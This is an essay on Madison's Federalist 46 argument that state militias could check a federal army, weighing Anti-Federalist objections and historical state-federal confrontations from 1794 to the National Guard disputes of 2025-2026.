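Musket fire falls between the two laws. *The Wiener Path Integral Interpretation of the 3:1 Combat Rule* (2025) assigns the linear law to ancient hand weapons and modern indirect fire, and the square law to direct fire, which would include muskets. But a musket was accurate only at short range, smoke soon hid the targets, and a general could not have placed 500,000 men, or even 50,000, where they could all fire at once. The table is therefore a rough guide at best, and the same paper notes that models of this kind have given unsatisfactory results for particular historical battles because chance plays such a large part.

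The equations also assume that everyone keeps fighting until he is hit. In the eighteenth century a battle usually ended when one side ran away, often with most of its men unhurt. Militiamen who run after the first volley contribute almost nothing, however many are on the rolls. Smith thought this was the militia's real weakness.

### Smith's objection and the Revolutionary War

Smith wrote that a militia "must always be much inferior" to a well-trained standing army, no matter how the government trained it. He thought firearms had made discipline harder to keep, because noise, smoke and "invisible death" surrounded men from the moment they came within range of cannon, whereas men in an ancient battle could see whatever was about to kill them. In his view, only soldiers with a long habit of obedience would stay in order under those conditions.

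Smith supported this with ancient history. Philip of Macedon's permanent army conquered the Greek militias, and Hannibal's veterans defeated Roman militiamen at Trebia, Trasimene and Cannae. When militias won, it was generally against other militias. These examples are less decisive than Smith made them sound, because he classified armies partly by how well they fought. In his account, the Romans began the war against Hannibal as a militia and had become a standing army by the time they beat him.

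But Smith had a serious reason for that reclassification. He held that any militia became a standing army after several campaigns in the field. If the war then under way in America lasted another campaign, he wrote, the American militia "may become in every respect a match" for the British regulars.

The militia's record in the Revolutionary War was mixed. On the war's first day, 19 April 1775, Massachusetts militiamen fired from behind walls and trees at a British column returning from Concord, and the column might not have reached Boston without reinforcements. At Camden, South Carolina, in August 1780, an American army outnumbered the British but collapsed because the militia from Virginia and North Carolina ran, most of them without firing a shot. Five months later, General Daniel Morgan won at Cowpens, in the same state, after telling his militiamen to fire only a couple of volleys and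 then withdraw behind his regulars.

Smith's remark about militias beating other militias fits King's Mountain, on the border between the Carolinas, where American militiamen destroyed a force of about a thousand men in October 1780. Almost everyone in that force except its commander was an American loyalist. The remark fits Saratoga less well. In the autumn of 1777, thousands of militiamen joined the regulars closing in on General John Burgoyne in upstate New York, until the Americans outnumbered him roughly three to one. He surrendered his whole army. Regulars did most of the hard fighting, but militiamen made it very difficult for him to retreat.

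George Washington, who had to plan campaigns around the militia, thought badly of them. After the British beat him on Long Island in August 1776, whole companies and sometimes whole regiments of militiamen went home. In a letter to Congress that September, he compared relying on the militia to leaning on a broken staff. He complained that men fresh from their farms panicked at the noise of battle, came and went as they liked, used up his supplies and taught his regulars bad habits.

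Washington had a reason to put it strongly, since he was trying to persuade Congress to enlist soldiers for the whole war. But he did not change his mind afterwards. According to *Militias and Militia Service*, he then proposed training militiamen for twelve to twenty-five days a year, and Congress did not adopt the plan. In 1790 Knox proposed thirty days a year for men of 18 and 19, but only four for most of the others. He thought it impracticable to discipline "the mass of the people" all at once. So two men who had led American soldiers through the war doubted that the militia, as it stood, was ready for another one. But members of Congress still regarded a well-regulated militia as the country's first line of defence, according to *The Formative Years*, a history of the United States Army.

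Colonial law also made turnout harder. Governments could usually draft a militiaman for no more than about three months and were not supposed to send him outside the colony. These rules suited men who had crops to bring in, but they also kept the militias of different colonies apart, which was their most serious weakness under the square law.

### Gibbon's objection and Madison's reply

Gibbon, like Madison, accepted that an army could be at most a hundredth of the population, but he drew the opposite conclusion. He wrote that no amount of strength, skill or weaponry would let one man keep a hundred others in constant subjection, and that a tyrant with a hundred armed followers could not hold down a district of ten thousand peasants. But he thought that, at the same ratio, an army of a hundred thousand trained men could rule ten million people as a despot would.

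Gibbon thought that discipline works only when enough soldiers act as one body. A hundred soldiers are too few, because ten thousand peasants in one district can surround them. Ten million subjects outnumber an army of a hundred thousand by the same ratio, but the army can march together and they cannot assemble to meet it. The army is therefore the larger force wherever it fights, as well as the better one. Gibbon was describing, without the mathematics, the same weakness that the square law shows in thirteen separate militias.

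Madison's imagined army had 30,000 men to control three million people, which puts it between Gibbon's two cases and much closer to the larger one. If Gibbon's rule holds at that size, Madison's army could rule the country.

Gibbon, however, was describing the subjects of the Roman emperors, who had no government of their own that could raise troops against Rome. Americans had state governments that could raise troops, which is why Madison relied on the states. The army would lose the advantage Gibbon gave it if the states could bring their militias together. Otherwise, Gibbon was probably right.

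Madison also appealed to recent experience. He doubted that regular troops so outnumbered could ever conquer the militia he described, and he thought the people who knew most about the "late successful resistance" to Britain would be the most inclined to call such a conquest impossible.

The Revolutionary War is a better test of Madison's argument than it may seem, because the British army was about as large as the federal army he later imagined. In the summer of 1776, Britain assembled more than 30,000 soldiers around New York, in a country of some 2.5 million people. By Gibbon's proportion, that should have been enough to control it. The British took New York and won most of the battles that year, but they never controlled much more than the ground they occupied. When they left a district, the local militia usually took it back, and militiamen attacked foraging parties and kept loyalists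 from organizing. The war therefore supports Madison on the narrower question of whether such an army could have "conquered" the militia.

The Revolutionary War is weaker evidence that the states would have won. Britain had to send men and supplies across three thousand miles of ocean, whereas a federal army would have been close to its sources of food and money. The Americans also had French muskets and loans, and a French army and fleet fought alongside them at Yorktown in 1781. Madison's states might have found a foreign ally, but he did not mention one.

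The Americans also had the Continental Army, the regular force that Congress raised and Washington commanded. Its soldiers stood at Camden after the militia ran, and Morgan's militiamen withdrew behind them at Cowpens. In the war Madison imagined, the regular army would have been on the other side. The states would have had to turn militiamen into regulars, which Smith thought would take a few campaigns. Once they were paying for an army of their own, Smith's limit of one hundredth of the population would have applied to it too.

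## How did the Anti-Federalists answer?

The most important reply came in October 1787, more than three months before Madison's *The Federalist 46*. In *Federal Farmer, no. 3*, a critic writing as the Federal Farmer described a version of the balance-of-force argument that he had already heard. People told him that the yeomanry, the ordinary landowning farmers, could take care of themselves because they held most of the property, had weapons and were "too strong a body of men to be openly offended". He agreed that the farmers were strong but doubted that the Constitution would leave them strong. Patrick Henry, who led the opposition in Virginia, also called the militia "our ultimate safety". Both men disagreed with Madison about whether the militia would still be armed, trained and under state direction when the country needed it.

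### Losing strength without noticing

The Federal Farmer thought the farmers could lose their strength within twenty or thirty years "by means imperceptible to them". Each member of the House would represent thirty or forty thousand people, he reasoned, and a district that large would rarely elect a man who thought as ordinary farmers did. Congress could then pass laws on taxes and armies with hardly any members to object on the farmers' behalf. He expected it to raise a large army as soon as it had the money, since an army offered pleasant jobs to young gentlemen of good family. He doubted that the two-year limit on funds would help much, because later Congresses would seldom stop paying an army that already existed. Meanwhile, Congress could reorganize the militia until most men in it were useless.

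The Federal Farmer worried that the militia would shrink, and Madison's answer to the fear of a slow build-up does not address this. Madison asked how an army could grow for years without voters and states noticing, but watching the army's size would not reveal a decline in the militia. Suppose the army stays at 30,000 and the number of armed and trained militiamen falls by a tenth each year from Madison's half million. After twenty-five years about 36,000 militiamen are left, and an advantage of seventeen to one has almost disappeared.

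At the Virginia ratifying convention on 14 June 1788, George Mason said that forty years earlier a governor of Pennsylvania had advised Parliament that disarming the colonists was the best way to enslave them (reprinted in The Founders' Constitution). According to Mason, the governor recommended that Britain avoid doing this openly and instead "let them sink gradually" by neglecting the militia. The colonial militias still fought in 1775, so Mason's story shows only that someone had thought of the method.

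Luther Martin, a Maryland delegate to the Philadelphia convention who campaigned against ratification, wrote in *Genuine Information* (1788) that citizens "might even esteem it a favor" if the government neglected the militia, because they would be free of militia duty and could get on with their own business. This is the most convincing part of the Anti-Federalist case because it does not require a plot. A farmer who loses a day's work to every muster is glad when the musters stop, whether officials want to weaken the militia or only to save money.

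Madison had said something similar in the Constitutional Convention's closed sessions. According to the *Records of the Federal Convention*, he told the delegates on 23 August 1787 that the states already neglected their militias, and that the more they became one nation, the less each would rely on its own defences and "the less prepare its Militia for that purpose". He concluded that the national government had to take charge of militia discipline. He may have been right, but five months later he was asking New Yorkers to rely on state militias that he had expected the union to weaken.

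The Federalists answered publicly that Congress would make the militia stronger. James Wilson, in the *Pennsylvania Ratifying Convention*, argued in December 1787 that men without uniform weapons and drill were "no more than a mob in a camp". If a soldier dropped his musket and a companion picked it up, the companion's cartridges would not fit. Wilson's remedy was sensible if Congress chose to apply it, but the Constitution gave Congress the power to improve the militia without obliging it to do so.

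### The select militia

The Federal Farmer objected to proposals to train only a fifth or an eighth of the men able to bear arms. He expected the chosen men to be young, eager and nearly without property. They would "answer all the purposes of an army", while everyone else would be defenceless. The Pennsylvania delegates who had voted against the Constitution made the same prediction in *The Dissent of the Minority of the Pennsylvania Convention* in December 1787. They added that military courts could fine the young men, flog them or sentence them to death.

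Under such a plan, a fifth of Madison's half a million militiamen, or 100,000 men, would be in the select militia. If they joined an army of 30,000, the government would have 130,000 trained men against 400,000 untrained ones. If only a third of those 400,000 had guns, the highest share that DeLay's estimate for the colonies allows, about 133,000 could fight. The two sides would then be roughly equal in number, without Congress having enlisted any more soldiers. This calculation assumes that the whole select militia would side with the government, which Hamilton thought absurd.

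Hamilton, who wanted a select corps because he thought it futile to drill everybody, asked where fears would end "if we may not trust our sons, our brothers, our neighbours". That is a fair reply to anyone who imagined the corps as a standing army under another name, since its members would live at home and James Burgh had blamed barracks life for turning soldiers against civilians. But it does not address what would happen to everyone else. *Federal Farmer 18*, dated January 1788, argued that select corps always led governments to neglect the general militia, until "the substantial men, having families and property" had no weapons and did not know how to use them. Oliver Ellsworth, a supporter of the Constitution, had predicted the same thing at Philadelphia, saying that a select militia would bring "a ruinous declension of the great body of the Militia".

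As a safeguard, Hamilton proposed inspecting everyone else's weapons once or twice a year. But this was only advice to a future Congress, and he admitted that nobody could foresee how Congress would reason about it. The Federal Farmer wanted the Constitution itself to require a militia of all men capable of bearing arms. He insisted that they all own weapons and learn to use them, "especially when young", but not that they all serve in every emergency.

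The Philadelphia convention had considered two compromises but adopted neither. John Dickinson of Delaware suggested giving the federal government control over a quarter of the militia at a time, so that it would train everyone by rotation. Mason, who had also suggested a select militia, moved to limit federal regulation to a tenth of the militia in any one year. Dickinson's plan would have addressed much of Hamilton's complaint about cost without creating a permanent corps, though it would have trained men more slowly.

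Both sides also appealed to the states' power to appoint officers. The Federal Farmer called it the only real influence over the militia that the states would keep. Hamilton thought it was enough, and so did Edmund Randolph, the governor of Virginia, who told his state's convention that officers would be attached to whichever government had appointed them. But Madison had tried to weaken this protection at the Constitutional Convention in August 1787, when he moved that the states appoint only officers "under the rank of General officers", which would have left the generals to the federal government. Roger Sherman of Connecticut called this "absolutely inadmissible", and the motion failed by eight states to three.

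### Who would arm the militia?

Edmund Pendleton, president of Virginia's ratifying convention, had suggested that if federal officials abused their power, the people could meet in convention, take the power back and punish them. In his speech of 5 June 1788, Patrick Henry asked how they would enforce the punishment: "Will your Macebearer be a match for a disciplined regiment?" The macebearer was the man who carried the assembly's ceremonial mace. Henry also objected that Congress, which was to arm the militia, "may or may not furnish" the weapons. He thought it ridiculous that the states would be left with a right to appoint officers over men who had neither muskets nor training.

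Henry's objection challenges two of Madison's premises, that the citizens have arms and that state officers lead them. It depends on reading the Constitution's militia clause as Henry and Mason did, as a strict division of powers in which neither government could do the other's part. On that reading, if Congress failed to arm the militia, a state could not legally arm it instead.

Mason thought Congress might also ruin the militia by using it too much. It could march men from Georgia to New Hampshire and keep them under harsh military law until they begged for a standing army to replace them. Hamilton had already mocked critics for fearing both that the government would drag the militia across the continent and that it would crush liberty with an army. Martin replied in *Letters, no. 3* (March 1788) that the two fears were consistent, because a government might harass militiamen "the better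 to reconcile them to the idea of regular troops". He was right, though neglect seems the more likely danger, since it would cost the government nothing and wouldn't anger farmers as much as marching them a thousand miles.

Madison replied to Mason that the power to arm the militia was "concurrent, and not exclusive", so both governments could use it. He added that the states had neglected the job when they alone were responsible for it. John Marshall, later Chief Justice of the United States, gave a fuller legal argument on June 16, 1788. He argued that the states had held this power before the Constitution and kept whatever it did not take away. "If Congress neglect our militia, we can arm them ourselves", he said, adding that Virginia could import arms.

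Marshall's reading was better, because the clause does not forbid the states to buy muskets. At Philadelphia, Rufus King of Massachusetts, speaking for the committee that drafted the clause, had explained that "arming" meant setting the kind and calibre of weapons and regulating how they were supplied, whether by the men themselves, their states or the national treasury. Henry argued that if the power to arm was shared, the power to appoint officers must be shared too. George Nicholas, another Virginia Federalist, pointed out that the Constitution expressly reserved appointments to the states.

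Henry's best point was that if the Federalists really believed the states could arm their own men, writing it into the Constitution could do no harm. Madison objected that other amendments, such as one requiring a state's consent before its militia could leave, would cripple the common defence, but he had no comparable objection to this one. Mason had even said that he would accept that part of the Constitution with this single exception.

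Yet Henry weakened his case by admitting that Virginia's legislature had passed laws "for many years" to get the militia completely armed and was still far from succeeding. Nicholas asked whether the men would be "worse armed than they are now". An amendment would have protected the states from a hostile Congress, but it would not have given Virginia money for muskets or made its citizens readier to drill.

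William Grayson, another opponent in Virginia, worried that Congress might arm some states and neglect others. He said Britain kept thirty thousand select militiamen in England and neglected the militias of Scotland and Ireland. Marshall replied that uneven treatment was more likely if each state looked after itself. His reply dealt well with the risk of carelessness but poorly with the risk of favouritism, because a government that wanted to isolate a troublesome state would have good reason to arm that state's neighbours first.

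Virginia ratified the Constitution by 89 votes to 79. Teaching American History's *Virginia Ratifying Convention* describes a promise beforehand that the first Congress would consider changes. The state's list of proposals, *Virginia Convention's Proposed Amendments*, included Mason's proposal that each state could organize, arm and discipline its militia whenever Congress neglected to do so. The United States Senate rejected this proposal, according to Halbrook's *The Right of the People or the Power of the State*.

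### A legal limit on the army

Madison trusted the country's limited means to keep the army small, but the Federal Farmer wanted a legal limit. In his eighteenth letter, dated four days before *The Federalist 46*, he proposed that Congress raise no more than about 2,000 men on its own authority in peacetime and 12,000 in war. It would have to ask the states for any more. A state that failed to send its share could not delay the others, because federal officers could raise the men and charge the state for them. But a fixed number of state legislatures could veto the request. He also wanted Congress to renew the army by law every year.

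These figures capped the troops Congress could raise without the states, not the total size of the army. That limit bears more closely on tyranny, because a usurping government would have to ask its intended victims for more soldiers. It would also have stayed fixed as the country grew richer, while Madison's would have risen. The Federal Farmer also noticed a problem with Madison's reliance on the thirteen state governments. The Constitution forbade them to keep troops in peacetime without the consent of Congress, and he expected federal taxes to leave them little revenue, so they would begin a war with no regular soldiers and little money.

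Hamilton had argued earlier in January 1788 that making an army unnecessary would prevent one more surely than "a thousand prohibitions upon paper". Madison used the same reasoning in Virginia to defend federal power over the militia. Henry answered that this argument "destroys itself", because it asked for a power while denying that Congress was likely to use it. Both sides had a point. A cap of 12,000 troops might have been dangerous in a war with Britain, although the states could have supplied more men. But if Congress was unlikely to want a large peacetime army, a limit on one would hardly have restricted it.

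Nicholas gave a more candid reason for keeping the power. He doubted that men used to "the peaceable occupations of domestic life" could defeat skilful veterans, so he thought the country needed regular troops in case a strong army invaded. This does not flatly contradict Madison, who expected the militia to win by outnumbering the enemy. But it does mean that Federalists were calling the militia inadequate against an invasion while arguing that it would be irresistible against a tyrannical government.

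Virginia proposed milder limits than the Federal Farmer's. It wanted to require a two-thirds vote in both houses for any peacetime army and to limit enlistments to four years except in war. The enlistment limit would have made it harder for soldiers to become the separate class that Burgh had described. Neither limit became part of the Constitution.

### Whose orders would the militia follow?

On 16 June Henry tested the idea of shared power over the militia with a hypothetical case at the Virginia convention. If people were threatening to rebel in Virginia, the state would want its militia at home, but Congress might order it elsewhere. "The call of Congress must be obeyed", he said, so the state would lose its share of the power just when it needed it.

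Madison replied that the states governed their militias, and could use them as they thought proper, except when the men were in actual federal service. Nicholas found it incredible that Congress would call the men away at such a moment. These answers are reasonable for ordinary government, but they do not help in the war that Madison imagined in *The Federalist 46*, where Congress is the enemy and decides when federal service begins.

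Luther Martin reported that opponents of the militia clause at Philadelphia had called federal power over the militia, on top of an unlimited power to raise armies, "the last coup de grace to the State governments". In this view, Congress would treat the first state to prepare its militia against arbitrary federal measures as guilty of rebellion or treason, and would send in troops. Martin also claimed that some delegates had openly wanted to stop the states from using their militias to "thwart and oppose" the federal government. Martin opposed the Constitution, and Madison's notes of the debates of 18 and 23 August contain nothing so blunt, although Madison was not neutral either.

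Madison's words in Virginia support Martin's reading of the danger, though not his account of anyone's motives. Madison said the federal government needed the power to suppress insurrections because "a whole state may be in insurrection against the Union". A state resisting federal tyranny would look just like that to the government it was resisting. Congress could then claim a constitutional right to issue a federal call-up, which would order the same half million men whom Madison had counted on the states' side to serve under the President's command. The men might ignore the call-up, but the states would then depend on militiamen disobeying an order issued in the Constitution's name, and Madison had not said whether they would.

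## What happened when state and federal forces confronted each other?

The war Madison imagined, between a federal army and the combined state militias, has never happened. But state and federal forces have faced each other, or prepared to, often enough to test most of his premises separately. In the first case, six years after *The Federalist 46*, the militia marched for the federal government.

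### The Whiskey Rebellion, 1794

Farmers in western Pennsylvania had resisted a federal tax on distilled spirits for three years. In July 1794 several hundred of them attacked and burned the house of the regional tax inspector, and on 1 August about 7,000 people gathered outside Pittsburgh. The regular army had only a few thousand men and was fighting Native nations in Ohio, so President Washington turned to the militia. Before he could call it out, the law required a federal judge to certify that the courts could not suppress the resistance. James Wilson, by then a justice of the Supreme Court, certified this, and Washington asked four states for 12,950 militiamen.

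Governor Thomas Mifflin of Pennsylvania thought the courts should have more time, but he complied. Governor Henry Lee of Virginia commanded the whole force. Some men in Pennsylvania and Maryland rioted rather than be drafted, but most of the force marched, and the rebels dispersed before it reached them.

The officers held their commissions from the states, as Madison had expected, but they enforced a federal tax because their governors regarded the farmers as rebels rather than victims. Madison had counted these militiamen on the states' side, yet within about two months they were serving under the President. Events better supported Hamilton's view in *The Federalist 28* that militia from elsewhere could put down a local rising.

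### Virginia and the "test of resistance", 1799

In 1798, during a naval conflict with France, Congress made it a crime to publish malicious falsehoods about the federal government and gave the President power to deport foreigners. The legislatures of Virginia and Kentucky passed resolutions calling these laws, the Alien and Sedition Acts, unconstitutional. Congress had also authorized a provisional army of ten thousand men for up to three years, according to *Jefferson, Meriwether Lewis, and the Reduction of the United States Army*. By then Hamilton was a major general, second in command to Washington.

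On 2 February 1799 Hamilton wrote about Virginia to Theodore Sedgwick, who had asked the Massachusetts convention in 1788 whether free Americans would ever enlist to enslave their brethren. According to the archive summary in Hamilton, *Responding to the Kentucky and Virginia Resolutions*, he first stressed winning over public opinion and suggested a committee to consider whether the acts were constitutional. But he also advised collecting a good force, moving it towards Virginia on a pretext, and then enforcing the laws to "put Virginia to the Test of resistance", as quoted in Brewminate's *State Sovereignty and Hamiltonian Constitutionalism*. He did not want to use militiamen for this, telling Sedgwick that on the march of 1794 he had constantly feared many of them would go home.

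Virginia had about half a million white inhabitants. By Adam Smith's lower fraction, 100,000 of them were men of military age, or ten for every soldier in a federal army that never reached its full strength. But Virginia was isolated, because no state except Kentucky endorsed the resolutions and several northern legislatures condemned them. Madison had expected an attack on state authority to alarm every state, but a federal army moving against Virginia in 1799 might have had the support of most of the others.

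Hamilton's angry suggestion in the letter never became an order. President John Adams made peace with France, taxpayers resented the cost of the troops, and Congress disbanded the extra regiments in 1800. Jefferson then won the presidency on a promise of deeper cuts. These events are good evidence for Madison's belief that voters would notice a military build-up and stop it.

### The disputed election of 1801

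Jefferson nearly lost the presidency because he and his running mate, Aaron Burr, received 73 electoral votes each. The House of Representatives had to choose between them, and for six days neither could win a majority of the states. Some members of the Federalist party, which took its name from the Constitution's supporters, discussed having Congress put someone else in charge.

Governor Thomas McKean of Pennsylvania prepared to resist. He explained in *Letter from Thomas McKean to Thomas Jefferson (March 21, 1801)* that his party would have accepted Burr as President but not a third man. He had drafted a proclamation ordering every civil and military officer in the state to obey Jefferson as President, and he would have told the militia to be ready. He had secured "arms for upwards of twenty thousand" and brass field guns. He also planned to arrest any member of Congress found in Pennsylvania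 who had taken part in "the treason". In Virginia, Governor James Monroe arranged for riders to bring him news from Washington and was ready to recall the legislature. Jefferson warned his opponents that the middle states would arm if they tried to install anyone else.

The regular army had only a few thousand men, most of them on the frontier or the coast, so the state militias easily outnumbered it, as Madison had predicted. He was also right that state governments would anticipate a usurpation and have officers in place to oppose it. But Pennsylvania was not united. McKean's allies lacked a majority in the state senate, and he had prepared a separate document for the eleven senators on his side to sign.

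The House elected Jefferson on its 36th ballot, after a Federalist from Delaware gave way. The governors' preparations may have helped, but so may assurances from Jefferson's friends about what he would do in office. McKean's account comes from a letter recommending friends for federal jobs, and he had burned the papers that would confirm it. Despite these doubts, 1801 is the closest recorded case to the one Madison described, in which state governments prepare to use their militias against an unlawful federal government and the danger passes without a fight.

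### New England keeps its militia at home, 1812

Madison was President when the United States declared war on Britain in June 1812. The regular army had about 7,000 men, and the federal government had asked Massachusetts alone to hold 10,000 militiamen ready. Most New England leaders opposed the war, and the governors of Massachusetts and Connecticut refused to hand over their men. They argued that the Constitution allowed a call-up only for invasion, insurrection or the enforcement of federal law, and that nobody had invaded.

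The judges of Massachusetts's highest court advised that the governor, not the President, decided whether an emergency existed that allowed the President to call out the militia. Chief Justice Theophilus Parsons had earlier assured the state's ratifying convention that thirteen legislatures would oppose a usurper. Madison told Congress that if states could block a call for the militia in this way, Americans were "not one nation for the purpose most of all requiring it".

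New England's governors used their control of the militia to restrain Madison, who had himself praised state control. In *The Militia Clauses and the Original War Powers*, Daus-Haberle (2021) calls the militia a "constitutional ejection seat" for removing a tyrant, and adds that even unenthusiastic militiamen could hamper an executive's plans. The governors only hampered Madison, denying him troops for his invasion of Canada, which failed. They never had to face an army marching on Boston.

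States also lost control of their militiamen once the men had entered federal service. In November 1813 the governor of Vermont ordered home a brigade of his militia that was serving at Plattsburgh, New York. Its officers, whom the state had appointed, refused, replying that they were under federal command. In Federalist No. 46, Madison had counted on such officers to side with their states.

The Supreme Court later settled most of the legal dispute in the federal government's favour. *Exposing the Second Amendment* (2001) describes two cases that began with militiamen who ignored a call to service. In *Houston v. Moore* (1820), the justices held that a man entered federal service when he arrived at the meeting place, not when he received the order, but they also agreed that federal law overrides conflicting state militia law. In *Martin v. Mott* (1827), they upheld the President's power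 to call out the militia against invasion and ruled that his judgment that an emergency existed was binding on everyone else, so a state that then kept its militia back would be breaking the law.

### South Carolina stands alone, 1832–33

In November 1832 a convention in South Carolina declared two federal tariffs void within the state from the following February. Governor Robert Hayne enlisted about 25,000 volunteers and told them to drill near their homes, to avoid an accidental clash with the federal garrison at Charleston. The entire United States Army had about 6,000 men. President Andrew Jackson sent warships and reinforcements, and Congress authorized him to use force.

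South Carolina's volunteers outnumbered the army by four to one, but Jackson planned to use volunteers too. He said he had offers of them from every state and could march 200,000 men within forty days. He was exaggerating, but no other state joined South Carolina, and about two in five of its own voters had backed candidates who opposed nullification. Several thousand of these Unionists formed their own military companies. Madison also rejected the state's claim that it could cancel a federal law.

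The crisis ended when Congress lowered the tariff and South Carolina withdrew its ordinance. The state gained something by arming, since Congress might not have compromised so quickly with an unarmed state. But if it had come to war, the militias of the other states would have fought for Jackson and decided the outcome.

### The Civil War

By the spring of 1861 seven southern states had left the Union to protect slavery, and in April their forces fired on Fort Sumter in Charleston harbour. The regular army had about 16,000 men. President Abraham Lincoln asked the states for 75,000 militiamen. The governors of Virginia, North Carolina, Tennessee and Arkansas refused, and their states joined the rebellion. Most of the other governors sent men.

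Union forces in the Civil War far exceeded Madison's limit on the size of an army. The force that General George McClellan led against Richmond in June 1862 had a total strength of 156,838, according to Civil War Months' *Putting Men in Motion in Virginia* (2022). That was more than five times the largest army Madison had thought the whole country could support. By the end of the war, the Union had about a million men under arms, or between 4 and 5 percent of the roughly 22 million people in the loyal states.

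But the Confederacy would have been in trouble even if the limit had held, because the people were divided. State-appointed officers led most of the regiments on both sides, and people within the same state were divided too. *Lee's Invasion of Northwest Virginia*, a fiercely Unionist history, describes how Virginia's secessionist government sent troops across the Alleghenies against loyal inhabitants, and says that the troops, mostly from the Shenandoah Valley, had little enthusiasm for it. Virginia's loyal western counties became the state of West Virginia. Roughly 100,000 white men from the seceding states fought for the Union.

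So did about 180,000 Black soldiers, most of whom came from the enslaved population that Madison had left out of his count.

The Confederate states held out for four years, while the farmers of the 1794 Whiskey Rebellion, who had no state government behind them, lasted about four months. This suggests that Madison was right about how much organized state governments strengthen a rebellion.

### From militia to National Guard

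By the late nineteenth century, compulsory militia service had lapsed almost everywhere. The states relied on volunteer companies, which most states called the National Guard. The Militia Act of 1903 made these volunteers the country's "organized militia" and offered them federal money and weapons. In return, the Guard had to meet federal standards, including at least 24 drills and five days in camp each year.

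Congress tightened its control in two further steps:

- In 1916 it increased the training and the pay, required every guardsman to swear an oath to the United States as well as to the state, and gave the federal government a say in who could be an officer.
- In 1933 it enrolled each guardsman in two organizations at once, the Guard of his own state and a reserve of the United States Army.

A governor ordinarily commands the state's National Guard and can use it to respond to floods or riots. A federal call-up puts the same people, with the same rifles and trucks, under the President's command. The governor then has no authority over them until the President releases them. In *Perpich v. Department of Defense* (1990), the Supreme Court confirmed that the federal government can order the Guard to train, even abroad, over a governor's objection.

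The states accepted all this willingly because they had never paid for a good militia themselves. The result combines two things the Anti-Federalists had feared. The trained force is a small part of the population, as the Federal Farmer had predicted of a select militia, and most citizens have no military training. The states still appoint the officers, but the federal government equips the force and can take it from them by order.

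### Little Rock, 1957

In September 1957 Governor Orval Faubus of Arkansas posted a few hundred guardsmen around Central High School in Little Rock, where they turned away nine Black students whom a federal court had allowed to enrol. A judge ordered him to stop, and he withdrew the troops. A white mob then gathered at the school. On 24 September President Dwight Eisenhower sent about a thousand paratroopers and put the whole Arkansas Guard, some 10,000 men, under federal command, which took it out of Faubus's control.

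At Little Rock in 1957, the Arkansas guardsmen outnumbered the federal paratroopers by about ten to one. They were local men under officers from their own state, and many of them probably agreed with Governor Faubus about segregation. When President Eisenhower signed an order putting them under federal command, they obeyed him and spent the rest of the school year protecting the students whom some of them had kept out three weeks earlier. Madison's advantage in numbers depended on whose orders the men would accept, so the state lost it when they accepted the President's.

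Faubus kept resisting without soldiers, and the following year he closed the city's high schools. In Constituting America's *Federalist No. 46* (2010), the lawyer David Kopel argues that Congress, rather than federal troops, ended southern resistance to desegregation with the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which cut off federal education money to segregated schools. He thinks federal grants have upset Madison's balance more than the army has, because states that depend on the money must do as Congress wishes.

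### Whose liberty did the states defend?

Madison treated state governments as the people's defenders, but in Little Rock the state government oppressed the nine students and the federal army protected them. The same was true on a far larger scale in 1861. South Carolina, where most people were enslaved, had been the state most ready to resist federal power. Even its quarrel over tariffs was partly about slavery, because its leaders feared that a government strong enough to impose the tariff could also interfere with slaveholding. Among the governors who readied troops against federal authority in these confrontations, only McKean and Monroe were not defending slavery or segregation.

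Kopel, who admires Madison's argument, points out that states have also obstructed federal power in a good cause. Northern states resisted the Fugitive Slave Act, under which federal officers seized people who had escaped from slavery. The federal government was on the side of oppression then, and it would have been worse if the North had had no power to resist. But the northern states resisted mainly through their laws and courts, and seldom used their militias.

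Arguably, any check strong enough to stop a tyrannical federal government will sometimes protect a tyrannical state government. Defenders of the balance-of-force argument must accept this harm, which has been serious. Armed states make it harder for the federal government to impose its will, and whether that leaves people freer depends on what each government is trying to do.

### The Guard disputes of 2025 and 2026

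In June 2025, after protests in Los Angeles against immigration raids, President Donald Trump called up 2,000 members of the California National Guard and then 2,000 more, over Governor Gavin Newsom's objections. According to Fortune (2025), no president had deployed a state's Guard without the governor's permission since 1965, when Lyndon Johnson sent guardsmen to protect civil rights marchers in Alabama.

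Trump relied on a law that allows a call-up during an invasion, during a rebellion or the danger of one, or when the President cannot enforce federal law "with the regular forces". The troops reached Los Angeles on 8 June, and California sued the next day (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025). The district judge ruled against the call-up on 12 June. A week later, three Ninth Circuit judges suspended his order and let the President keep control of the troops while the case continued (*Newsom v. Trump*, 2025).

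The appeal judges insisted, however, that courts could review the President's decision. According to the summary of the Ninth Circuit's *State of Oregon v. Trump* (2025), which concerned a similar call-up in Portland, their test requires the decision to reflect "a colorable assessment of the facts and law within a range of honest judgment". This standard is lenient, but it gives a President less freedom than *Martin v. Mott* seemed to.

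In October Trump called up 300 members of the Illinois Guard to protect federal officers in and around Chicago, and the next day he sent guardsmen from Texas, whose governor supported him. This was the reverse of the mutual aid Madison had expected, since Texas soldiers came to help the federal government against the wishes of Illinois.

In *Trump v. Illinois*, decided on 23 December 2025, the Supreme Court refused to let the National Guard deployment in Illinois go ahead. The government relied on a law that lets the President call up the Guard when he cannot enforce the law with the "regular forces", which it said meant civilian officers such as immigration agents. The Court thought the term probably meant the United States military, so the President must be unable to enforce the law even with the military. But the Posse Comitatus Act forbids soldiers to enforce the law unless the Constitution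 or Congress has expressly authorized it. The government had not identified any such authority for Illinois, so it had probably failed to meet the condition for calling up the Guard. Justice Samuel Alito, joined by Justice Clarence Thomas, objected that the state had given up the argument about "regular forces" in the lower courts, and said he would have accepted the President's judgment.

The Guard's deployment in Los Angeles ended after this ruling. On 23 October 2026 a divided panel of the Ninth Circuit decided the California case against the President as well. It found that his claim of a rebellion was not even "a colorable assessment", according to the California governor's press release, *Ninth Circuit Rules Trump's Federalization of California National Guard Was Illegal* (2026). In *Ninth Circuit Rules Trump Illegally Federalized National Guard in Los Angeles*, the law professor Ilya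 Somin (2026) notes that the decision had little immediate effect because the troops had left months before, but he thinks it will matter in later disputes over emergency powers.

The governors won in court, and none ordered the Guard to disobey. Guardsmen in California served under the President for months while judges considered whether he had the right to command them. State appointment of officers did not prevent this. The governors relied on judges to rule in their favor and on the President to withdraw his troops after he lost.

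Governors keep more control over Guard troops they lend than over those called into federal service. WTOP News' *Democratic-led states face backlash over National Guard deployments in Washington* (2026) reports that the Guard's deployment in Washington, D.C., grew in the summer of 2026 for the 250th anniversary of independence, partly with troops from Democratic-led states. Governor Gretchen Whitmer of Michigan threatened to withdraw her state's troops if the administration used them for a presidential task force, according to Lonsdorf's *Michigan governor threatens to pull troops from D.C.* (2026). Newsom could not make that threat about Los Angeles because the federal government had already taken command of his guardsmen.

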